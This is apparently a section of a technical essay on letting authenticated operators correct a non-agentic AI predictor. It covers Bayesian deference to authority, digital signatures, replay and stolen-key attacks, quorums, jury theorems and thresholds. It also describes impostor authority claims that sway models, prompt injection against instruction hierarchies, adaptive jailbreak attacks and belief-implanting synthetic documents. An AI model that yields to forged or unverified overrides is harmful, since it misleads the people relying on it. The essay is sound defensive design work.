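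Acceptance, in Cohen's sense, also commits a person to whatever they can see follows from the claim. A simple override changes only the one answer. In the example of the two wells, an operator who overrides the answer about the first well leaves the answer about the second at 2%, although the correction suggests that the kit is blind. The illness forecast doesn't change either, and the guardrail still treats the water as safe when it estimates the harm from other answers.

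The software could come closer to real acceptance by adding the corrected claim to the context of every later query. The predictor would then answer each question on the assumption that the first well is contaminated. The probability that the second well is contaminated would rise to 50%, and the probability that someone who drinks from the first well falls ill this month would rise from about 10% to 50%. The answer without the assumption would still be available for comparison.

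This method fails if the claim contradicts a factual record, for the reason given earlier. As operators add more claims to the context, some may contradict each other. And because the mechanism that spreads corrections also spreads mistakes, a false claim now affects every answer that depends on it. The simple override prevented this.

Forged overrides are another risk. An attacker who gets into the channel doesn't have to persuade the predictor of anything. For example, a water company could pose as the inspector and suppress a true warning about its well, and the withheld answer would look like ordinary caution.

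Limiting the channel to withholding answers would stop an attacker from using it to publish falsehoods, but would also stop an honest operator from publishing a correction. Showing the predictor's estimate beside the override helps users notice a suspicious override, but it leaves them to decide which to trust, and they may have less information than either the predictor or the operator.

### Should authority replace the predictor's evidence?

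The different channels reflect different views of what authority is for. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in the 1980s that a legitimate authority's directive replaces some of a person's own reasons rather than just adding to them, an effect philosophers call preemption. Linda Zagzebski later applied the idea to belief, arguing that an expert's view can replace a person's own reasons for and against a claim. Jennifer Lackey disagrees, arguing that people should treat experts as advisers whose word is evidence to weigh with other evidence.

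Raz argues that the authority has already considered the other reasons, so anyone who adds them again counts them twice. The arithmetic supports this in some cases. Suppose a well is equally likely to be clean or contaminated before testing, two kit readings together favor "clean" by 100 to 1, and a laboratory test favors "contaminated" by 1,000 to 1. Combined, the results give odds of 10 to 1 that the well is contaminated, a probability of about 91%.

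If the operator has seen only the laboratory test, they will report 99.9%, and the predictor should combine this with the kit readings to reach 91%. But if the operator has seen both, they will report 91%, and the predictor should adopt that figure. If it counted the kit readings again, it would get 9% and contradict the operator using evidence the operator had already taken into account.

Under Bayes's rule, a predictor should replace its estimate with a competent operator's if the operator has already used all the predictor's evidence, and weigh the two estimates if the operator hasn't. A predictor trained on millions of documents will often have evidence the operator hasn't used, but it may lack information about what the operator has read. A useful privileged channel would therefore record what evidence operators used as well as what they concluded.

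Raz also argues that if an expert is right more often than I am, I may do worse by overriding the expert when I feel sure of myself than by always following the expert. This applies to the claims that depend on the blind kit, where the predictor's confidence is misplaced. It doesn't apply where the predictor is more accurate than its operators, and replacing its estimates there would add errors. Designers could let an inspector's word replace the predictor's estimate on a named list of subjects, but they would have to know in advance where the predictor is weak.

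Lackey's main objection is about experts who say something outrageous. If the expert's word has replaced all my own reasons, I can't recognize that the claim is absurd or monstrous. A predictor should not automatically accept an operator's entry that "arsenic is harmless to drink", but it would if the entry were treated as a factual record or tagged as always believed. A defender of preemption can reply that a person's own reasons still help decide who counts as an authority. But then an outrageous claim has to count against the expert, so the person is again weighing the expert's word against their own reasons.

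Raz was writing mainly about what people should do, and Zagzebski about what they should believe. A system with separate estimates and outputs can treat action and belief differently. It can let an inspector close a well immediately, whatever the predictor's odds, while the predictor weighs the inspector's statement as evidence. If the predictor's estimate remains at 0.01%, the disagreement with the inspector is a good reason to test the water again.

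### Corrections made for the sake of their effects

Operators may correct an answer because they dislike its effects. Suppose the predictor gives a 30% chance that a town's water supply will fail this summer, and residents start hoarding water. Officials might enter a correction saying the supply is secure to stop the hoarding.

Such corrections conflict with the condition meant to keep the predictor free of goals. Bengio and colleagues require that nothing in the training objective, the update rule or the choice between trained versions reward or select a predictor for the consequences of its answers. They don't apply this condition to operators' corrections, so the conflict is an inference from their requirements.

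The inference is most direct for the weights. If officials have developers retrain the network whenever an answer causes trouble, the effects of its answers determine how it changes. The same is true if developers train several versions and keep the one that draws the fewest complaints. Over many rounds, either practice would favor predictors whose answers have effects the officials like, even if nobody intended it.

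Corrections to the evidence are less clear-cut. The training objective may still depend only on a fixed dataset, as the rule requires, but the dataset now contains officials' preferences recorded as factual claims. A false record entered to calm the public would violate Bengio and colleagues' assumption that nobody has chosen the data to steer events, even if the training code stayed the same.

The problem can arise even if every correction is true. Suppose the predictor has wrongly called 100 clean wells contaminated and 100 contaminated wells clean. False alarms cause angry meetings, so officials find and correct 90 of them, but only 10 of the false reassurances. If retraining fixes exactly the errors they report, the number of errors falls from 200 to 100, but 90 of those left are contaminated wells that the predictor calls clean. A network that generalizes from the corrections might also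 learn to give fewer warnings about wells that nobody has checked.

Operators can still learn from consequences. If people fall ill after the predictor labelled a well clean, the illness is evidence about the water, and Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add such observations to a later dataset. The hoarding is not evidence against the predictor's answer, because it shows only that the answer was unwelcome. The predictor has no access to an operator's motive, and the
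statement "the supply is secure" is the same whether an engineer has inspected the pumps or a mayor wants to keep people calm.

Developers could reduce the problem by handling the two kinds of correction separately. An operator who thinks an answer is harmful could ask the software to withhold it, since Bengio and colleagues allow the guardrail to consider consequences under explicit, audited rules. An operator who thinks an answer is false could submit evidence for a later training run. Testing randomly chosen wells would also reveal false reassurances that nobody complains about.

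## Authenticated operator input

A privileged channel needs a way to keep out people who aren't operators. Holtman defines a corrigible agent as one that doesn't resist changes to its goals by "authorized parties", which leaves open how to identify those parties. A predictor can't tell who is authorized just by reading what people write.

### Why a stated identity is only more testimony

Suppose a message begins "I am the district health inspector". These words are evidence that the sender is the inspector only if real inspectors write them more often than impostors do, and an impostor who wants an inspector's influence will always write them. If real inspectors introduce themselves in 90% of their messages and impostors in all of theirs, the introduction has a likelihood ratio of 0.9, which is very weak evidence that the sender is an impostor. In contextualized data, the message shows only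 that somebody claimed to be the inspector.

Language models often give such claims far more weight. In the MED-STRESS test, the senior doctor and chief of medicine often swayed GPT-4o, although only the user's word supported their titles.

A secret password would be better evidence because outsiders don't know it. But the operator has to send it with every message, so anyone who intercepts one message can attach the password to their own messages. A digital signature avoids this problem because the operator never sends the secret.

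### What a digital signature proves

Each operator has a private key, which they keep secret, and a matching public key, which anyone can have. The operator uses the private key to compute a signature from a message, and other people use the public key to check the signature.

In a toy version of RSA, a widely used signature scheme, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the message 4, the operator raises it to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. Anyone can check it by cubing 16, which gives 4,096, and dividing by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the message. If somebody changes the message to 5 on the way, the check still gives 4, not 5, so the software rejects it.

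Anyone could find the private key in this example, because it can be computed from the factors of 33. Real RSA keys use numbers of 600 digits or more that nobody has publicly factored. Real systems also sign a short digest of the message, computed so that finding another message with the same digest is impractical.

A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly this message. It doesn't show that the signer owns the key, that nobody was threatening them, that they had good grounds for the message, or that the message is true.

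The Scientist AI's two kinds of record suggest a way to keep these questions apart.

| Statement | Status in the dataset |
|---|---|
| "This signature matches this message and the inspector's public key" | Factual record, as the output of an executed program |
| "The inspector sent this message" | Hypothesis, very probable unless somebody else has the key |
| "The well is contaminated" | Hypothesis, with the signed message as evidence |

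If the contextualizer recorded the last statement as fact because the signature was valid, the predictor would treat an inspector's mistake as certain, and no later evidence could correct it.

### A signed correction, step by step

Suppose the inspector learns that a village's well is contaminated and wants to correct the predictor.

1. The inspector writes a message containing the claim, the laboratory report behind it, the date, an expiry date, a serial number, and the name of the predictor it is meant for.
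2. A small hardware device signs the message. The device never releases the private key, so malicious software on the inspector's computer can't copy it, although it might trick the inspector into signing something else.
3. Ordinary code outside the model checks the signature against a list of authorized keys. The list also limits what each key can do. The inspector's key might cover wells but not medicines.
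4. The code rejects the message if it has expired, if its serial number has appeared before, or if somebody has revoked the key.
5. The code adds the message and its time of arrival to a log, and only then passes the correction on.

Ordinary code should check the signatures, because a language model that judged them by reading might accept a convincing excuse for a missing one. The code computes a remainder and compares two numbers, so an excuse in the text can't make up for a missing signature.

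The serial number and expiry date prevent replay, in which someone resends an old message. Suppose the village cleans its well in June, and in October a seller of bottled water resends the inspector's warning from March. The signature is still valid because the inspector did sign the warning. Replay could also make one correction count several times.

Revoking a stolen key stops only later messages. If a thief copies the inspector's key on 1 May and the inspector notices and revokes it on 20 May, every message that arrived in between is suspect. The thief could also date a new message to April, so the software has to rely on its own record of when messages arrived.

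Each log entry can include a digest of the previous entry, so deleting or altering an entry later breaks the chain. Outsiders who kept a copy of the latest digest can detect this. The log also gives the predictor a track record for each key, which forged messages can't damage because they fail authentication.

These precautions make some true corrections harder to deliver. A villager who tested the water has no key, and an inspector who has lost the signing device can't use the channel until someone issues a new one. Both can still give the predictor their corrections as ordinary testimony, but that has less effect.

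### The Byzantine generals

Signatures also help when several parties relay a message. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) imagined a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. The loyal lieutenants must all follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

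With unsigned messages, no method can guarantee this unless more than two thirds of the generals are loyal. For example, no method works for three generals if one is a traitor. Suppose a lieutenant receives an order to attack, but the other lieutenant reports an order to retreat. The first lieutenant can't tell whether the commander sent different orders or the other lieutenant is lying, and so has to attack in case the commander is loyal. For the same reason, a lieutenant who receives an order to retreat has to retreat. A disloyal commander can therefore divide the army by sending each lieutenant a different order.

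If nobody can forge a signature, a lieutenant can no longer misreport a loyal commander's order. If a commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants can discover the betrayal by showing each other both. They then follow a rule they chose beforehand, such as retreating. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that the loyal generals can now agree however many traitors there are, as long as messages between them get through.

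The result would be useful if several copies of a predictor ran in different places. A bribed inspector might sign "the well is clean" for one copy and "the well is contaminated" for another, and software that exchanged signed messages between the copies would reveal the contradiction. But if a disloyal commander signs the same disastrous order for everyone, every loyal lieutenant will carry it out. The protocol will still have worked correctly, because the two conditions require only that loyal lieutenants agree with each other and that they obey a loyal commander.

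### How much the base rates improve

In the earlier example with a million claims, false assertions contradicted 1 in 100 of the claims the predictor had right. Suppose the software now accepts only signed contradictions, which cuts the rate to 1 in 10,000.

| | Anyone can contradict | Only signed contradictions count |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine corrections | 900 | 900 |
| False contradictions | 9,990 | about 100 |
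| Share that are genuine | about 8% | about 90% |
| Errors left if the predictor always yields | 10,090 | about 200 |

Always yielding now removes four fifths of the predictor's 1,000 errors.

This improvement assumes that people without keys made nearly all the false assertions. If real operators wrongly contest 1 in 1,000 of the claims that the predictor has right, 999 false contradictions will carry valid signatures. Only 47% of signed contradictions will then be correct, and always yielding to them will leave slightly more errors than ignoring them all.

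To see the limit, let $f_{\text{out}}$ be the share of correct claims that outsiders contest and $f_{\text{op}}$ the share that operators contest by mistake, and suppose the two groups don't overlap. Operators contest 90% of the predictor's errors, so the likelihood ratio of a contradiction is

$$\frac{0.9}{f_{\text{out}} + f_{\text{op}}}$$

Perfect authentication reduces $f_{\text{out}}$ to zero but leaves $f_{\text{op}}$ unchanged. If $f_{\text{op}}$ is 1 in 10,000, the ratio is 9,000. That is enough to overcome thousand-to-one odds against a true claim, but it would raise the probability of a claim with million-to-one odds against it to only 0.9%.

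### What still gets through

A stolen key can undo the improvement. If a thief signs 10,000 false corrections, the genuine share falls back to about 8%. A daily limit on each key would help. Suppose the million claims cover a year, the code accepts at most 50 corrections a day from each key, and the inspector discovers the theft after a week. The thief can then send at most 350 false corrections, and two thirds of contradictions are still genuine. The limit would hardly affect honest operators, who together send about three corrections a day. Requiring several signatures would also make a single stolen key less useful.

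An insider with a valid key is harder to stop, because they know what genuine corrections look like and which claims the predictor can't check. Signatures help mainly afterwards, since the insider can't easily deny sending the message without claiming that someone stole the key. An operator acting under threat also produces a valid signature. Some security systems handle this with a second code that appears to work normally but raises an alarm, and operators could have a second key for the same purpose.

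An attacker who can't forge a signature may deceive somebody who can sign. For example, they might send the inspector a fake laboratory report, which the inspector passes on in good faith. The laboratory could sign its reports too, but then the attacker could tamper with the sample. Similarly, in 2020 attackers inserted malicious code into an update from the software company SolarWinds before the company signed it, and as many as 18,000 customers downloaded the signed update.

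Honest mistakes get through unchanged, because an operator's true and false corrections carry equally valid signatures.

### How deployed assistants rank speakers

AI companies already have to decide whose instructions a model should follow. OpenAI's policy is in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI introduced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The version from a year earlier (OpenAI, 2025) set out a ranking called the chain of command. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged.

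| Level | Where the instructions come from |
|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec itself, which no message can override |
| System | OpenAI, through the Model Spec or system messages |
| Developer | Whoever builds an application on the model |
| User | Whoever uses the application |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Model Spec that context can override |
| No authority | Quoted text, attached files, web pages, other tool outputs, and the model's own earlier messages |

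The application, which runs outside the model, labels each message with its role, so a user who types "this is a system message" still has only a user's authority. This resembles a signature check, except that the label shows which route a message took rather than who wrote it. If a developer pastes a stranger's text into a developer message without marking it as untrusted, the model may mistake the stranger's instructions for the developer's. Developers can also insert messages that the assistant never wrote and label them as the assistant's.

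OpenAI tells its model to ask for confirmation before any consequential action when the origin of an instruction is unclear. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes an example from the current Model Spec, in which an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user if the bank details have changed. This check helps against a fraudster who has taken over a supplier's email account, but it fails if the fraudster has already convinced the user that the new details are right.

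The chain of command ranks instructions, not factual claims. Under the 2025 text, the model should treat anything without authority as "information rather than instructions". Like contextualization, this guards against hidden commands but not hidden lies. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention an August 2026 update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, an issue closer to the predictor's problem. Higher rank also doesn't imply more knowledge, since a developer outranks a user even if it was the user who tested the well.

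Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that its model Claude should trust Anthropic more than developers or users, but should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. If text in a user's message claims to come from a developer or Anthropic, Claude should normally trust it no more than it trusts the user. Claude can be less wary if the text asks it to be more careful, because it would usually accept that request from a user anyway.

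That exception makes sense for an assistant deciding what to do, but not for a predictor. Raising the probability that a well is contaminated isn't always the careful choice, and neither is lowering it, so a predictor has no safe direction in which to accept unverified corrections. Even for assistants, Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* includes claims of authority among the questions the constitution raises.

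### How well trained-in ranking holds

The application's code attaches the labels, but the model has to learn in training to respect them. According to KIberblick, OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

Tests in 2025 found that models often failed to prioritize instructions by their source. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave models 3,538 examples across nine tasks, some with instructions that conflicted across levels. The best open model resolved only 48% of these conflicts correctly. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on simpler conflicts, such as two incompatible formatting requests. Putting one request in the system message and the other in the user's message didn't reliably decide which one the models followed. Describing a request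 as coming from an authority or an expert, or as the view of a majority, had more influence. These models therefore gave more weight to a claim of status in plain text than to the label that software had attached.

Training can improve this. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5 mini on conflicts between instructions, using new attacks generated during training. The model's average score across 16 tests of whether it respected the ranking rose from 84% to 94%.

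A 6% failure rate may still be too high for a correction channel, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, an attacker would have a 71% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, but attackers also learn from their failures. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) adapted attacks to 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and hidden instructions, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of those defenses. By contrast, an attacker has no realistic chance of guessing a signature, even with repeated attempts.

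### When developers want a model to believe them

Developers sometimes need a model to believe them, but they also routinely lie to models in safety tests. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* develops Lukas Finnveden's proposal for dealing with this. It focuses mainly on AIs that have acquired their own goals and might cooperate in return for something they want, if they could trust the offer. A predictor has no use for such offers, but it still has to distinguish its operators' sincere corrections from their tests.

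Under the draft policy, a company reserves a pair of markers called honesty tags and promises never to lie intentionally in the text between them. Only designated administrators can use the tags, and only when a model might otherwise doubt something important. Software removes the tags, and close imitations of them, from everyone else's input. The company logs every use, and a compliance officer reviews the log and publishes a report each quarter.

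An honesty tag works more like a password than a signature, because the same marker authenticates any text inside it. Publishing the tags would make the policy more credible but would also help impostors. Forethought considers keeping the tag secret and publishing only a digest of it. To check a tag, the model would then have to compute the digest, which it can't easily do without an outside tool. The company could fake that tool's answer. A predictor that relies on signature checks has the same weakness, since whoever controls the checking code can tell it that any message is genuine.

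A company's past honesty matters because a model has to judge an offer by how often similar offers have been sincere. Suppose a company makes 10 sincere offers and 10,000 fake ones that look identical. A model that knows these numbers should give any one offer a 0.1% chance of being sincere. If the 10 sincere offers and only one of the fakes carry tags, a tagged offer has a 91% chance of being sincere.

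The model also needs evidence of how the tags have been used, so Forethought wants companies to include logs and internal discussions of the tags in the training data where possible, without removing evidence of violations. A company could fabricate all this, although Forethought thinks advanced models might be able to distinguish real discussions from synthetic ones. Experiments by Slocum and colleagues give reason to doubt this, because invented documents made models accept most of the false claims they tested. Forethought also leaves open what rules should apply when developers implant beliefs through training, which bypasses the tags.

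A company that rarely uses the tags will be slow to build a record of honesty. If a model starts by treating every rate of lying as equally likely, then after $n$ honest uses it should give the next one a $1/(n+2)$ chance of being a lie. That chance is about 8% after 10 uses, and it takes 998 uses to reach 1 in 1,000. Even a long record doesn't rule out that the company is saving its credibility for one important lie. Outside constraints could add some assurance, and Forethought suggests whistleblower protection and possibly contractual penalties for violations. None of these measures covers sincere mistakes, because the company promises only not to deceive.

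Safety testing can also damage the record. The draft allows false statements inside the tags when a model must withstand any possible input and the company can't filter the tags out. The company must then train that model not to treat the tags as a sign of truth.

To test whether a predictor resists false corrections from operators, researchers have to send it false messages that pass the signature check. If developers later added these messages to the dataset, the predictor could learn to distrust the channel. For example, if 900 of 1,000 signed corrections were true, adding 9,000 false ones from tests would cut the true share from 90% to 9%. Developers could avoid this by labeling the tests in the dataset afterwards. If the label were visible during the test, the predictor could discount the false correction because of the label alone.

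## Reliability thresholds

A valid signature shows whose key signed a correction, but the system's designers still have to set a reliability threshold, which is the level of trust or agreement a correction must reach before it takes effect. Thresholds belong mainly in the software around the predictor, because the predictor can adjust its estimate by any amount.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Suppose a correction has probability $p$ of being true. Accepting a false correction costs $F$, and rejecting a true one costs $M$. Accepting therefore costs $(1-p)F$ on average and rejecting costs $pM$, so accepting is better when

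$$(1-p)F < pM \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

*Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) derives the same rule for deciding when to treat a patient. The threshold is 50% if accepting a false correction is as bad as rejecting a true one, and 90% if it is nine times as bad.

The rule works only if $p$ is accurate. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives an example from screening for osteoarthritis, where missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is one third. Patients with a 40% chance of having the disease should count as positive. An overconfident model puts their chance at 23%, so it still classifies them as negative when the threshold is lowered from 50% to one third.

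This fault is more extreme when a predictor is confidently wrong. In the earlier million-to-one example, a true correction raised the probability of the truth to only about 1 in 10,000. The rule would accept that correction only if rejecting a true correction were about 10,000 times as bad as accepting a false one.

Moving the threshold makes one kind of mistake rarer and the other more common, but better information can reduce both. For example, the software could check each contested claim with independent laboratory tests that are each right 90% of the time.

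| Rule for accepting a correction | True corrections accepted | False corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A single test supports it | 90% | 10% |
| At least one of three tests supports it | 99.9% | 27.1% |
| At least two of three support it | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| All three support it | 72.9% | 0.1% |

With three tests, requiring more of them to support a correction keeps out more false corrections but also more true ones. Requiring two out of three keeps out more false corrections than a single test does, and lets in more true ones.

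### How many operators should have to agree

Designers can also require several operators to sign a correction. Suppose five operators hold keys. Each has a 5% chance of being compromised, which would let an attacker sign in their name, and a 90% chance of being available to sign a genuine correction. Assume for now that these events are independent.

| Signatures required | Chance that an attacker can forge a correction | Chance that operators can issue one |
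|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 99.999% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 99.95% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 99.1% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 91.9% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 59.0% |

A system with a single operator would have a 5% chance of forgery and a 90% chance of being able to issue a correction. Requiring three signatures out of five is better on both counts.

The best quorum depends on how harmful a successful forgery is relative to a missed correction. If attempted forgeries and needed corrections are equally common, and the two failures are equally harmful, requiring three signatures gives the lowest expected loss. If a successful forgery is 100 times as harmful, four are best. If a missed correction is 100 times as harmful, two are best.

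Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, study the same trade-off for people who protect their money with several keys. Requiring more of the keys to spend the money makes theft harder but can lock out an owner who loses one. They conclude that making keys more secure or easier for the owner to use justifies requiring more of them.

Only half of that conclusion holds for the five operators. With equal costs, raising each operator's availability to 99% increases the best quorum from three to four. But cutting the chance of compromise to 0.5% lowers the best quorum to two, because requiring two signatures would then stop nearly every attacker. Ray and Saraswathi get the opposite result because, in their model, better security makes each increase in the quorum more effective against thieves.

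Shared failures reduce the benefit of a quorum. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a flaw in the signing devices exposes all five keys at once, and a 4% chance that a network outage cuts off all five operators. Overall, each operator still has a 5% chance of being compromised and a 90% chance of being available. With three signatures required, the chance of forgery rises from 0.12% to 2.0%, and the chance that operators can issue a correction falls from 99.1% to 95.8%.

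This is still better than relying on one operator. But requiring all five signatures would no longer help much, because the chance of forgery would stay at 2.0% while the chance of issuing a correction fell to about 70%. If the operators' failures always coincided, requiring three of five signatures would be no better than relying on one operator.

### When honest operators share a mistake

The quorum calculation covers who can sign, but not whether the signers are right. The French mathematician Condorcet studied the second problem in 1785. His jury theorem applies to voters who choose between two answers, are each right with the same probability above one half, and err independently. As the number of such voters grows, the chance that the majority is right rises toward 100%.

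If five operators are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, and adding more operators lowers that figure further.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters' errors can be correlated even if they vote in secret and never speak to each other, for example because they rely on the same witness or learned the same method. The errors can be independent within each set of shared circumstances, but in some of those circumstances most voters will be wrong.

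Suppose the evidence is sound for 95% of claims, and each operator judges those correctly 90% of the time. For the other 5%, a misleading handbook reduces each operator's accuracy to 20%. One operator is right 86.5% of the time, and a majority of five is right 94.5% of the time. Adding more operators can't raise the majority's accuracy much above 95%, because a large group will almost always be wrong when the handbook misleads it.

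Majorities can also reject claims that are true but improbable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a climate panel that must decide whether temperatures will rise by 2.3 degrees. Even if they will, the evidence may fit nearby figures equally well, so most members may vote no. A majority may reject the correction of a confident error for the same reason, since such corrections often seem to contradict most of the evidence. Larger groups may also check less carefully, because each member feels less responsible for the result.

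Designers might ask several AI models to review corrections instead. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models had kept their individual error patterns but made their errors independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time.

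Kohli estimates the number of independent votes that a panel is worth as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

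Some of these questions were ambiguous, but the panel was also worth only about two votes on a separate test with definite answers. Choosing models from different companies didn't solve the problem, and asking them to reason in writing made their errors more alike. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth four to six votes, assuming annotators are interchangeable.

### Limiting the effect of one bad report

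Sometimes operators report a number instead of voting yes or no. Suppose five of them measure the arsenic in a well as 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7 micrograms per liter, and an attacker changes the 7 to 5,000. The mean jumps from 5.4 to 1,004, but the median stays at 5. The attacker would have to corrupt three of the five reports to move the median outside the range of the honest ones.

Statisticians measure this resistance by the breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) puts it close to zero for the mean of a large sample and at one half for the median. An estimate that never changes is perfectly robust, with a breakdown point of 1, but useless, like a predictor that ignores all testimony.

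Requiring three out of five signatures amounts to taking a median. If a signature counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the middle of the five values is 1 exactly when at least three operators sign. Multiplying the operators' likelihood ratios instead has the same weakness as taking the mean, because one operator who claims a ratio of a billion can outweigh all the others.

If some operators count for more than others, the software can use a weighted median. *Robust Scale Estimation in Additive Noise via Weighted Order Statistics* (2026) notes that the median stays bounded as long as the corrupted reports carry less than half the total weight. An operator with 60% of the weight could therefore single-handedly corrupt the result.

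A high breakdown point limits the damage a minority can do, but the majority can still be wrong. If three honest operators read the same wrong line of a report, the median will be wrong. A version of the jury theorem shows that median grades become more accurate as a group grows, provided the graders are independent and don't lean too strongly in one direction.

### Different thresholds for warnings and reassurances

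How bad a mistake is often depends on what the correction says. Suppose that drinking from a contaminated well is 20 times as bad as needlessly avoiding a clean one. A warning that a well is contaminated should then take effect if it is more than 1/21 (about 5%) likely to be true, while a reassurance that the well is clean should take effect only if it is more than 20/21 (about 95%) likely to be true. Both thresholds follow from closing the well whenever the chance of contamination is above about 5%.

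This makes some confident errors easier to correct in practice. In the earlier example with a million claims, an operator's correction raised the probability of the truth to only about 8%. If the correction warns that a well is contaminated, an 8% chance is enough reason to close the well. The predictor should still report 8%, because the serious harm from missing contamination doesn't make contamination more likely.

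Some of the developer policies described earlier already treat moves toward caution differently from moves toward risk. Claude can be less wary of unverified text that calls for more caution, and the bill-paying agent in OpenAI's example needs confirmation only for the riskier payments.

An attacker can exploit a low threshold for warnings by raising false alarms. Suppose operators correctly warn about 10 contaminated wells, while a seller of bottled water sends identical warnings about 1,000 clean ones. If needlessly closing a well does 1 unit of harm and leaving a contaminated one open does 20, closing all 1,010 wells does 1,000 units of harm and prevents only 200. Each warning has about a 1% chance of being true, which is below the threshold, so the software should ignore them all, including the 10 true ones.

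Signatures and daily limits would make this attack harder, but a deceiver can also disguise a reassurance as a warning. A false claim that the river is poisoned may send people back to a contaminated well. A false claim that chlorine is dangerous may persuade a village to stop disinfecting its water. In such cases, the designers must work out what people will do instead before they can tell which response is cautious.

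### Checking, waiting and provisional corrections

The software can also abstain from deciding until somebody checks. Suppose a test that always gives the right answer costs $A$. Testing is cheaper than accepting the correction if $A < (1-p)F$, and cheaper than rejecting it if $A < pM$. The software should therefore order a test when

$$\frac{A}{M} < p < 1-\frac{A}{F}$$

For warnings about wells, $F$ is 1 and $M$ is 20. If a test costs 0.5, the software should ignore warnings below 2.5%, order a test between 2.5% and 50%, and close the well without a test above 50%. The operator's 8% warning would now lead to a test. In the false-alarm attack, testing all the wells would be worthwhile only if each test cost less than about 0.2.

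*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) examines models that either act automatically or pass a case to a reviewer. If a wrong action costs as much as ten reviews, the upper threshold is 90%. For one well-calibrated model, this threshold gave an average cost of 0.248 per case, close to the 0.234 from a threshold fitted to data.

More extreme thresholds were less reliable. If a wrong action is considered 100 times as bad as a review, the threshold is 99%, but another model's accepted answers were less than 99% accurate in 29% of the test splits. Such a threshold is hard to check because the result depends on a handful of rare errors.

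Waiting gives other operators time to object. For example, a correction with three signatures might take effect at once, while one with a single signature takes effect after three days if nobody objects. This helps when the other operators are hard to reach, but people may drink contaminated water in the meantime.

Ray and Saraswathi describe a company that at first requires signatures from two of its three executives to spend its money. After a year, one signature is enough, in case the other executives have lost their keys. They find that a quorum should loosen over time if owners lose access faster than attackers gain it, and tighten if attackers gain access faster. A correction system that loosened its quorum automatically would be risky if attackers could steal keys slowly without anyone noticing.

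Another option is to accept a correction provisionally and cancel it unless someone confirms it. This lowers the threshold because accepting a false correction does less harm. Suppose a false correction does 30 units of harm if it stays in force, and rejecting a true one does 10. The threshold is then 75%. If a provisional correction expires within a day, and a false one therefore does only 1 unit of harm, the threshold falls to about 9%.

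Cancelling a correction doesn't always undo its effects. A village can reopen a well it closed by mistake, but people who drank from a contaminated well will still be ill. Provisional warnings are therefore usually safer than provisional reassurances. The software also has to stop attackers from renewing an expired correction every day, perhaps by requiring more proof for each renewal. Developers should enter a provisional correction in the dataset only as an operator's statement, not as a fact.

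Small mistakes can also add up, and an attacker might exploit this by splitting a large deception into many corrections that each seem too minor to need much proof. Bengio and colleagues note a similar problem with their guardrail, where many individually acceptable answers could together cause more harm than the designers allow. They suggest, among other options, an overall risk budget that each release uses up. A correction system could likewise limit the total effect of unconfirmed corrections.

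### Who decides how reliable an operator is

Every threshold depends on someone's judgment of the consequences. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the AI estimate the probability of harm and that people's tolerance for risk determine what to allow. People who drink from the wells may judge the consequences differently from the officials who would have to close them, so it matters who sets the threshold.

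The probability that a correction is true depends on how reliable the operator is. Designers could set a reliability score for each operator, but they may not know enough to do so accurately, and an operator who is right about wells may be wrong about medicines. The predictor could instead learn the scores from its data, as Bengio and colleagues intend. But if it scores operators by how well their corrections match its own predictions, it will give low scores to the operators who could show that those predictions are wrong.

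In the earlier example, operators contradicted the predictor on half the wells that depend on one test kit, and the disagreements alone couldn't show whether the kit or the operators were at fault. So if the predictor starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the kit works, the disagreements don't change those odds. The predictor then gives the operators low scores, which become a reason to reject their next correction.

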